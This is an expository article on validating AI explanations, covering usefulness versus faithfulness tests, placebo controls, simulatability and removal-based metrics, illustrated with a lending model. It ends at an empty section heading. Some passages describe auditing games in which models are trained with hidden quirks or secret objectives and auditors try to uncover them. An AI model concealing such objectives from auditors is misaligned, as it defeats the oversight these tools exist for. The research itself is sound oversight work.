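# Operational Validation and Faithfulness Validation of Model Explanations

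## The two questions to ask of an explanation

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. An explanation is a statement, picture, list of scores or diagram offered as an account of why a model produced an output. Researchers check explanations in two ways. Operational validation tests whether an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task, compared with a control. Faithfulness validation tests whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its output.

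An example shows how the two questions differ. A bank's lending model gives a refusal probability of 0.9 if the applicant's debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income) is above 40% or the applicant made a late payment in the last year. Otherwise it gives 0.1. Ana meets both conditions. The bank turns her down and sends her a letter that says "refused because of debt".

The letter does not help Ana get a loan. If she pays down her debts and applies again a month later, the model still gives 0.9, because the late payment alone is enough to produce that score.

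Whether the letter describes how the model decided depends on what "because of debt" means. If it means that high debt alone is enough to produce 0.9, the letter is true. If it means that Ana would have got the loan without the debt, which is probably how most applicants would read it, the letter is false. The bank needs only the model to check whether such letters are true, but it has to watch what applicants do with them to find out whether they help.

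The names of the two checks vary. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls them "utility" and "faithfulness", while *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, calls them "usefulness" and "fidelity". "Operational validation" comes from simulation modelling, which builds computer models of systems such as factories and queues. *History of Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent and Balci, 2017) traces the scheme it belongs to back to a report that Robert Sargent wrote for a US Air Force research centre in 1981. *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013) defines operational validation as determining that a model's output behaviour is accurate enough for the model's intended purpose, across the conditions the model is meant for. A separate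 step in the same scheme, conceptual model validation, checks whether the theories and assumptions behind the model are correct and whether its structure and causal relationships are reasonable.

Here the explanation is under test, and the model is what it explains. The borrowing is loose, since Sargent compares a simulation's outputs with those of a real system, while a tester of explanations compares how well people do with and without them. Both tie validation to a purpose. A simulation that has to answer several questions needs a separate validation for each, and Ana's letter likewise needs one for each use. An auditor who wants to count refused applicants with high debt, for example, could use the letter perfectly well.

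### What an explanation can look like

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it mattered. A rationale is a subset of the inputs, with no numbers attached. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes the attribution as a vector $\phi \in \mathbb{R}^d$ for a model with $d$ inputs and the rationale as a set $R \subseteq \{1, \ldots, d\}$. The usual way to turn an attribution into a rationale is to keep the $k$ inputs with the highest scores.

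The software could have chosen the reason in Ana's letter with the Shapley method, a common scoring rule that adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one brings. An applicant with neither of Ana's problems starts at a probability of 0.1. Whichever problem is added first raises the probability by 0.8, and the other then adds nothing, so each gets a score of 0.4. If the letter has room for only one reason ($k = 1$), the software has to break the tie, and it may choose "debt" only because it comes first in the list.

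The full attribution would not have helped Ana much either. Her Shapley scores would still be 0.4 and 0.4 if the model refused only people with both problems, or if each problem simply added 0.4. But paying off her debt would lower the model's output for her to 0.1 under the first rule and 0.5 under the second, and would not change it under the real one. Sun notes the same weakness in scores for single words of a text, which cannot show how words act together.

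Other explanations describe the inside of a model. One example is a circuit, which *Certified Circuits* (2026) defines as a minimal subnetwork that implements a particular behaviour or concept. Explanations can also be text, such as a sentence a language model writes to justify its answer, or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them for a model that was not built to be readable. The alternative is to build a readable model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes the two approaches by whether the readable parts lie on the computation path, so that changing them changes the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) grants that post-hoc methods can succeed but finds no guarantee that they will, because ordinary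 training rewards prediction without tying readable variables to it.

Even a readable model needs a faithfulness check. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone still has to verify. They cite attention weights, which researchers first thought revealed how language models work and later came to doubt. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, add that even a linear regression or a decision tree needs some explanation to mediate between the model and its user. In the lending example, the bank sent Ana a misleading letter even though the model's whole rule fits in one sentence.

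### Why neither verdict settles the other

Many uses of explanations need both checks. Ana needs an explanation that she can act on and that is true of the model, because she needs a favorable output from that model. A developer looking for the cause of a wrong prediction also needs both, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that an unfaithful explanation can misdirect the repair. But an explanation can pass both checks, either one alone, or neither.

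| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Works** | The bank tells Ana that high debt or a recent late payment is enough for refusal, and that she has both. She waits until both are behind her, and her refusal probability falls to 0.1. | The bank tells a clerk that the model refuses people with overdrafts. The clerk now predicts refusals well, although overdrafts are not among the model's inputs. |
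| **Does not work** | The bank sends Ana the model's source code. Every line is accurate, and Ana cannot read code. | The bank tells Ana that the model refused her over an outdated address. The model has no address data. She corrects the address and faces the same 0.9. |

The clerk succeeds because people with heavy debts or late payments also tend to have overdrafts. That correlation is all the clerk needs to guess which applicants the model will refuse. It would be useless to Ana, who could clear an overdraft without changing the model's decision.

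Not everyone accepts that an explanation can fall in this cell of the table. Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be faithful, at least to a high degree, and they treat success at predicting a model's outputs as a very direct measurement of faithfulness. The clerk is a counterexample to that second claim. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and defines a faithful explanation as one that should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The clerk would do worse on its test, which requires predicting the output for an altered input. If an applicant's debt is lowered and the overdraft stays the same, the clerk will wrongly keep predicting refusal. A prediction test can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation if it breaks the correlations that the explanation relies on, but not if it uses only ordinary applicants.

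### Plausibility, stability and accuracy

Ana's letter is convincing because debt is a familiar reason for banks to refuse people. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Their worst case is a judge who consults a model's forecast of reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

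Plausibility and faithfulness can move in opposite directions. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave two small open-weight language models inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model had to quote the words that supported its answer and write an explanation, either in the input language or in English. The researchers used the overlap between the quoted words and human rationales as a stand-in for plausibility. One of their measures of faithfulness was how often the answer changed when they masked the quoted words.

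On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, asking Qwen2.5-7B for English explanations raised their overlap with human rationales for Bengali from 0.375 to 0.507. For Hindi, it cut the share of answers that changed, from 0.719 to 0.461. Accuracy changed by at most 0.01 for any language and model. Overlap often rose while the share of changed answers fell, but there were exceptions. For Chinese, both fell, and on hate speech, English explanations tended to do worse on both measures.

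An implausible explanation may still be true. If a model flags a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem, Pinto and Paquette would look for the fault in the model. Text can also be accurate but unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) considers a pair of models, one that turns a network's internal numbers into text and one that turns the text back into numbers. The text might be a private code that the second model decodes without error but no person can read.

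Stability is a separate property. An explanation is stable if it stays the same across repeated runs, or under small changes to the input, the model or the data. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores stability as $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation under such small changes. The paper then considers an "explainer" that draws one random list of numbers and returns it for every input. Its output never changes, so $\Delta = 0$ and it gets a perfect score of 1. It also satisfies three of the paper's four requirements for reliability, failing only the one about treating duplicate inputs consistently. Similarly, a bank that gave debt as the reason for every refusal would score 1, even though the reason would be false for applicants with no debts.

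A faithful explanation need not be stable, though Pinto and Paquette maintain that it must be. The lending model's output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 when the debt ratio of an applicant with no late payments rises from 39% to 41%, and a faithful explanation has to jump with it. Still, instability is often a bad sign. Lago and colleagues tested heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that drove an output, on synthetic mammograms. The heatmaps shifted with the radiation dose and the rotation of the image while the model's accuracy held steady, and the researchers treat consistency as the first thing to check.

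Repeated runs can also disagree without any of them being false. If the tie in Ana's scores breaks at random, one letter may name debt and another the late payment, though either was enough for refusal. Circuits may have a similar problem on a larger scale. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the circuits a search method finds change when researchers resample the data, especially in larger models, and that this is consistent with several distinct circuits meeting the search criteria. The resampling scheme with the highest average error also produced circuits that matched the original model less well, so instability and unfaithfulness occurred together in that case.

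In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) study explanations of models that estimate a person's age from brain scans. They score reproducibility and faithfulness separately and keep only the explanations that pass on both. They caution that even then, a stable explanation "may still describe a stable shortcut", meaning a pattern that predicts well in the data without being part of the biology. The shortcut is a fault in the model, so a faithful explanation will include it.

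The model's accuracy is therefore a separate matter too. An explanation of the lending model can be entirely true even if the model is poor at predicting who will repay. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even combining an accurate model with a faithful explanation does not guarantee that we learn something about the world, such as why people default. Accuracy is how well the model's predictions match outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model, so neither measures whether the model arrives at its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.

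In one real case, networks detected a viral lung infection from chest X-rays, and heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between an image labelled positive and one labelled negative, which changed the output much more than swapping equally large patches chosen at random. The markers predicted illness only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

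Suppose next that the misleading feature is the patient's position, and that position goes with illness in every population that anyone can test. A model that uses position and a model that uses signs of the disease then make identical predictions on all available data, so testing on that data cannot tell them apart. A sick patient in a healthy patient's position would distinguish them, but researchers have to know enough about the disease to create or find that case. Finally, suppose that a model is right on every possible input. Two such models can compute the same outputs by different internal steps, with only one matching the real mechanism of the disease, and both can have perfectly faithful explanations.

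Oh and Jin argue that if a modeller constrains the model in advance so that it can represent only the right causal structure, that structure comes from the modeller's prior knowledge and not from the two checks. This seems correct, but its scope is limited. They accept that accuracy can justify trusting a model's predictions, and that explanations can suggest hypotheses when there is outside evidence to test them against. Ana can ignore the problem because her question is about the model, but it does affect an economist at the bank who reads "high debt leads to refusal" off the same model and concludes that high debt causes default.

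## Operational validation: testing whether an explanation works

Operational validation measures an explanation's gain for a particular kind of user, task and setting. The gain is the mean performance $\bar{P}$ of people who have the explanation minus that of people who have a control:

$$\text{gain} = \bar{P}_{\text{explanation}} - \bar{P}_{\text{control}}$$

Depending on the task, performance could be the number of correct decisions, the time they take or, for people in Ana's position, the share of refused applicants who later get a loan. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same difference, with accuracy as the performance measure, and calls it the behavioral value of an explanation.

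### Choosing the control

The same explanation can pass or fail depending on the control. Suppose loan officers at Ana's bank see the model's recommendation and make the final decision. The bank asks four groups of officers to judge the same 100 past applicants, whose repayment records it has. The model's recommendation is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20.

One group sees only the recommendation. Another also sees a real explanation. A third sees a placebo explanation, which is text that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision. In this example, the software wrote it for a different applicant. The last group gets a simpler tool, one line showing how often the model has been right about similar applicants. All the numbers in this example are invented.

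| Officers see the recommendation and | Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 60 | 12 | 68 |
| the real explanation | 68 | 14 | 74 |
| a placebo explanation | 68 | 14 | 74 |
| the model's track record | 66 | 10 | 76 |

Officers made 6 more correct decisions with the explanation than with the recommendation alone, the same number as with the placebo, and 2 fewer than with the track record. If the bank had run only the first comparison, it would have concluded that its explanations work. Any other text would have done as well, because seeing text made officers accept the recommendation more often, and the recommendation was usually right. If the model had been right only half the time and officers had accepted its recommendations at the same rates, they would have made 57.5 correct decisions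 per 100 with or without the text.

Placebos have had similar effects in real experiments. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several, including one in which placebo explanations made people agree with an AI classifier much more often than no explanation did. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with an AI's help. Heatmaps of the words behind the AI's prediction improved their decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer divided 30 people into three groups to try a nutrition recommender, and found similar levels of trust with placebo and real explanations. The study was small and measured trust, not performance.

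*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did measure performance at judging how large a model's error was. Every condition included the input features and their Shapley scores. Two conditions added a written narrative, either about the prediction in question or, as a placebo, about a different one. Accuracy was 0.450 with no narrative, 0.479 with the real one and 0.458 with the placebo, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Real narratives still raised confidence, and placebos probably did too. The study does not rule out a useful effect, since its interval estimate for the odds ratio of a correct answer with a real narrative runs from 0.68 to 2.28.

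A placebo from another case can also do harm, for example by showing a loan officer debts the applicant does not have. A real explanation could then outperform the placebo without helping, so a careful test also keeps the group that gets no explanation.

Expectations are another reason to use a placebo. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, a 2024 article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, reports an experiment in which people performed better when they believed an AI was helping them. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that this effect may have biased many studies of people working with computers in favor of AI systems.

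Researchers also have to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice it comes with. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had 48 people make parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with the recommendation plus an explanation about fairness. Without the recommendation-only condition, researchers could not tell whether a gain came from the explanation or the recommendation.

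The mix of test cases also affects how useful explanations appear. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether texts were written by humans or AI, either unaided or with explanations from one of six methods. Half the texts were by humans and half by AI. A pilot suggested that some methods' explanations leaned towards "human". Such explanations improve accuracy on human texts and reduce it on AI texts, so their average gain depends on the proportion of each in the test. The researchers therefore estimated the effects on human and AI texts separately. They also accounted for differences between participants and between texts, because each participant made many of the 14,789 judgments.

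### Three levels of test

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels that researchers still use.

An application-grounded test has real users do the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. It measures whether the explanation serves its purpose, so a good result is strong evidence. But the test is slow and expensive, and experts have little time to spare. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanation with one that a human wrote for the same purpose, which is a demanding control.

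A human-grounded test uses a simplified task that ordinary people can do. It costs less, has a larger pool of possible participants, and lets the researcher vary one thing at a time, such as how long people have to read. But the simplification may remove whatever made the real task hard. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, point to evidence that realistic tests can give very different results from simplified ones. They also find that user studies contradict one another, with some showing no effect from explanations and others showing harm.

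In a functionally-grounded test, the researcher scores explanations without involving people, using a measurable property that is supposed to make explanations good, such as having few features. This is cheap, and it suits methods that are not ready for users and cases where experiments on people would be unethical. But the score means little unless someone has shown that the property helps people. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim mention that researchers have often considered decision trees interpretable, but Sokol and Vogt cite work in which drawings of decision trees misled people into thinking that the top feature was the most important.

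Many recent tests use language models in place of people. The model is a proxy when the explanation is meant for human readers, but an AI agent that will use the explanation itself, for example in an automated audit, is the real user.

### Decisions and reliance

The most direct measure is how many decisions people get right, but how long they take also matters. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which graph-like explanations of image classifiers made people take 140% longer to answer questions, while ordinary heatmaps did not slow them down. An interactive version of the graphs cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

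Accuracy alone can miss a change in which recommendations people accept. In the invented example, the officers with explanations made six more correct decisions, but they also accepted two more of the model's mistakes. If a bad loan costs the bank far more than a lost customer, the explanations could leave the bank worse off. Researchers therefore also measure whether people rely on the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

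*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions noticeably more accurate. Much of the extra reliance came on trials where the AI was wrong. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but reporting only accuracy would have hidden the pattern.

A test of reliance must include enough AI mistakes for people to detect. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that if the AI is nearly always right, people who believe everything do well, and every explanation looks good. Its experiment fixes the AI's accuracy in advance and avoids problems that people can easily solve themselves, since they would not need the explanation.

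### Predicting the model

Simulatability is how well a person or program can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. It matters to people who monitor a model, even if they disapprove of its behavior. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical language model that explains that it refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". This is a bad rule, but if the explanation is accurate, a monitor can work out which harmless prompts the model will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

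A written explanation can leak the output that the predictor is supposed to guess, a problem that Sun notes. "Refused because of debt" contains the answer. Recent tests get around this by asking about a different input. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor $P$ sees a question $x$, the model's answer $y$ and an altered question $x_{\text{cf}}$. It predicts the model's answer to the altered question without the explanation $e$ and then with it:

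$$\hat{y}^{(1)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, x_{\text{cf}}), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)}_{\text{cf}} = P(x, y, e, x_{\text{cf}})$$

The gain is the difference in accuracy between the two predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides it by the room for improvement, to get a normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

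For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the NSG is 30%.

The researchers applied this to 18 language models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted that model's answers for real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. They helped most on diabetes diagnosis (43%) and least on moral dilemmas (6%).

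Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

These gains are relative to having no explanation. The researchers also tried a harder control, replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The NSG fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Explanations from other families therefore provided most of the benefit, though a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across all five families.

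The researchers attribute the remaining advantage to self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for self-knowledge in another way and found no sign of it. They trained two small language models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's, and neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

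Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as language models, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Explanations helped both to predict answers to altered questions. Accuracy rose by about 0.31 for the weaker of two language-model judges and by about 0.15 for the stronger. The stronger judge gained less largely because it could already predict more of the answers without explanations.

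Simulatability is close to behavioral faithfulness, which is agreement between an explanation and how the model's outputs respond to changes. Both compare the outputs an explanation implies with the actual outputs, and Hong and Roth treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. But their results show a difference between the two. Both judges saw the same explanations of the same model, so faithfulness was the same, yet the gain was half as large for the better judge. A predictor may already know the information in an explanation, or may be unable to read it, as Ana cannot read the bank's source code. A predictor can also succeed with a false explanation, as the clerk does when predicting refusals from overdrafts.

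### Planted faults and audits

An auditor who asks why a model behaves strangely usually has no known correct answer to check an explanation against. In an auditing game, researchers create one by training a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret objective. They then measure whether a tool helps an auditor, often an AI agent, find the quirk. Karvonen and colleagues report that several tools that read activations (the numbers a network's layers produce while processing an input), including natural language autoencoders, have clearly helped in such games.

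They then tested three of these tools on behavior that nobody had planted. An AI agent searched language models' responses for oddities and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

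Next, a different agent read the original exchange and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. The control agent had only this text, while the others could also query one of the tools up to five times. On 1,294 such claims about Gemma, none of the tools helped. The change in score stayed between −0.012 and +0.004 when the researchers varied the number of queries and the amount of text that the tools covered, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

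They suggest that the contrast arises because a planted quirk tends to show up in a tool's output as something absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, which an auditor can look for. The cause of a natural behavior is usually in the prompt already, so the auditor needs the link between that cause and the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

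The agents could not edit the prompt or the model's activations, because that would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against tools that intervene. It also covers only causes that changing the prompt can reveal. Real audits use these tools on harder questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model privately suspects it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on the easier questions a bad sign for the harder ones, which seems reasonable, though it is an extrapolation.

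Their paper also tests guessing, which takes very little work. Two older Claude models are given only a description of the strange behavior in each of four published cases where an autoencoder had pointed to the cause. In every case, each model named the cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

### Acting on an explanation

Explanations can also help developers change a model. The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) urges researchers to compare methods that rely on explanations with prompting and fine-tuning, and not only with each other. It cites a benchmark, AxBench, on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. The paper also calls for evidence that a change affects only the intended behavior. If a neuron controls the sentiment of a review, adjusting it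 should alter the tone but not the facts. One of the paper's success stories is a robot-learning project that traced bad behavior to particular training demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

More broadly, they propose judging interpretability research by its actionability, meaning how far it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. Testing this requires a control, because a developer who would have fixed the model anyway by rewriting the prompt has gained nothing from the explanation.

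Actionability has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely a piece of work spells out an action, from "could inform safety research" at the low end to exact instructions at the high end. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful. Work that extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters is high on both. Some proposals for checking scientific models are concrete but untested. Early research on circuits was low on both, although later work built on it.

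That last example supports an objection by the researcher David Bau, who defends curiosity-driven work because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and ask only that the field keep track of actionability. They also don't think usefulness is enough, since their criteria include whether an explanation correctly identifies the components that cause a behavior.

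### How many papers test on people

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that few papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research papers. They found 18,254 English-language papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. When they also required a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", 253 remained. They read these, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested their methods on people. That is 54% of the papers they assessed and 0.7% of all the papers they found. Ashley Suh said in the laboratory's announcement that the team had expected 30% or 40%.

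The true share is probably well above 0.7%. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and its phrases included "user test" and "user interview" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. But they cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated their methods with users. Some of the 18,254 papers use explanations for scientific discovery, where the researchers concede that broad testing on people is probably unnecessary.

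However, not all 128 papers carried out operational validation. Suh and colleagues counted any experiment with people, and many of the papers only measured plausibility, by asking participants whether a method seemed explainable or more explainable than an obviously worse one. Thirteen papers omitted the number of participants. Even Lago and colleagues, who make usefulness one of their four criteria for medical AI, tested only the other three in their mammogram study.

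### What a pass certifies

Passing the test shows that an explanation helped those users on that task with those inputs. Changing any of these can reverse the result. Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behavior. The explanations helped weak language models predict what the explained model would do, but they misled strong models with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

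The choice of inputs matters just as much. When Hong and Roth added background facts to their questions, the stronger judge predicted 63% of the answers without an explanation, and the weaker judge predicted 41%. This left little room for explanations to help the stronger judge, though they helped it more on other kinds of altered questions. A researcher who used only the questions with added facts might have concluded that the explanations were nearly useless to that judge.

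Ana's bank would also have to test an explanation again if it retrained the model or started lending to a different group of people.

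## Faithfulness to behaviour: tests that change the input

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Researchers cannot apply this definition directly because it does not specify what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare it with an explanation. They therefore test for something measurable, usually by changing the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

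### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests then in use, but did not defend them. The lending model poses problems for all three.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It implies that a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions. The assumption makes sense only if faithfulness concerns outputs alone, because models can reach the same outputs by different steps. For example, two versions of the lending model might both stop as soon as they find a reason to refuse, but one checks debts first and the other checks late payments first. Both give every applicant the same output. For Ana, one stops at her debts and the other at her late payment, so accurate accounts of their steps would differ.

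The prediction assumption is that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. This is the basis for treating an unstable explanation as unfaithful. But the assumption can fail. The lending model gives 0.9 to an applicant with a debt ratio of 41% and no late payments, and also to a similar applicant with a ratio of 39% and one late payment, but for different reasons.

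The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Anyone who reads a list of scores as separate effects relies on it. The contributions are not independent in the lending model, where a late payment adds 0.8 to the refusal probability of someone with low debts and nothing to that of someone with high debts.

Jacovi and Goldberg think it is too easy to prove a method unfaithful, because such assumptions almost never hold completely. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model on some inputs, and a researcher who looks for a counterexample will find one. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, either for a particular model and task or for particular regions of the input. If Ana's bank gave debt as the reason in every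 letter, for example, the letters would be true for refused applicants with high debts and no late payments, but false for those with only a late payment. The bank could measure the size of each group and send the letter only to applicants for whom it is true.

They also want the test not to use correct answers as a standard. When a model is wrong, a faithful explanation has to give the reasons for the wrong answer. A test that rewards explanations for citing good evidence measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

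### Removing inputs and keeping them

Two of the best-known measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that process text. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its prediction on input $x$, and let $R$ be a rationale. Write $x_{\setminus R}$ for the input without the rationale and $x_R$ for the rationale alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x_{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(x_R)$$

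Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing what the model relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, because what the model relied on should be enough to support the prediction by itself. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a perfectly sufficient rationale scores 0.

To remove a problem from Ana's application, the bank can replace it with a harmless value, such as a debt ratio of 30% or a year without late payments. The table gives the scores for three rationales under the real lending model, which refuses people with high debt *or* a late payment, and under an imaginary one, which refuses only people with *both*.

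| Rationale | "Or" model: comprehensiveness | "Or" model: sufficiency | "And" model: comprehensiveness | "And" model: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Late payment | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the real model, the rationale "debt" has perfect sufficiency, because high debt alone produces a probability of 0.9. It also has the worst comprehensiveness in the table, because the late payment still produces 0.9 after the debt is removed. Under the "and" model, the same rationale has good comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency, because the probability falls to 0.1 both when the debt is removed and when only the debt is kept.

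Both measures are correct, but they test the two different meanings of "refused because of debt". Sufficiency tests whether debt was enough for refusal, and comprehensiveness tests whether Ana would have got the loan without it. It is unclear from the letter which meaning the bank intends.

The rationale that names both problems has ideal scores under both models. If a bank reported only these scores, Ana could not tell whether she had to fix both problems or whether fixing either one would be enough.

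Scores also depend on the length of the rationale. A rationale that names every input always has a sufficiency of 0, since keeping every input leaves the prediction unchanged. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length when they compare attribution methods. They keep as many top-scoring words as people typically marked in the same dataset, or average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score random rankings of the words, because the size of the drop depends on the model as well as on the explanation.

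On one dataset, a model had to decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim. Ranking the words by the model's attention weights scored little better than ranking them at random. The attention rankings averaged 0.037 for comprehensiveness and 0.122 for sufficiency, while random rankings averaged 0.034 and 0.122. A method called LIME did much better, with 0.212 and 0.014. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results, so it may have an advantage on a test that also alters the input.

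On film reviews, attention agreed best with the words people had marked, but its comprehensiveness was lower than LIME's (0.129 against 0.187). DeYoung and colleagues think this suggests that attention's explanations are plausible but may not be faithful. However, they call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Checking the numbers in an attribution

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use an attribution only to pick out the most important inputs. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests the numbers themselves. It treats the attribution $\phi$ as a forecast of how the output will change:

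$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\phi^{\top} I - \left[f(x) - f(x - I)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the researcher chooses. The term $\phi^{\top} I$ is the drop in output the attribution predicts, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

We can write Ana's application as $x = (1, 1)$, with a 1 for each problem she has. The researcher could remove just one problem, choosing each with probability 1/2, or always remove both.

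| Scores for debt and late payment | Infidelity, removing one at a time | Infidelity, removing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

Removing one problem at a time never changes the output, so the best attribution under that test gives both problems a score of 0. Removing both together lowers the output by 0.8, so any two scores that add up to 0.8 are perfect under that test. Ana's Shapley scores of 0.4 and 0.4 pass, but so do 0.8 and 0, which attribute the whole drop to debt.

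Yeh and colleagues prove that the attribution with the lowest infidelity depends on the distribution of changes made to the input. The gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to each input, is best for tiny changes to one input at a time. Occlusion scores, which record the effect of removing each input, are best when each input is set to zero in turn. Shapley scores are best for a certain weighted mix of removals. Infidelity therefore cannot show which of these methods is best in general.

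They see this flexibility as useful because it lets researchers choose the changes they care about. For images, they remove square patches instead of scattered pixels. They argue that removing scattered pixels reveals little because the neighboring pixels contain nearly the same information.

### Why the tests disagree

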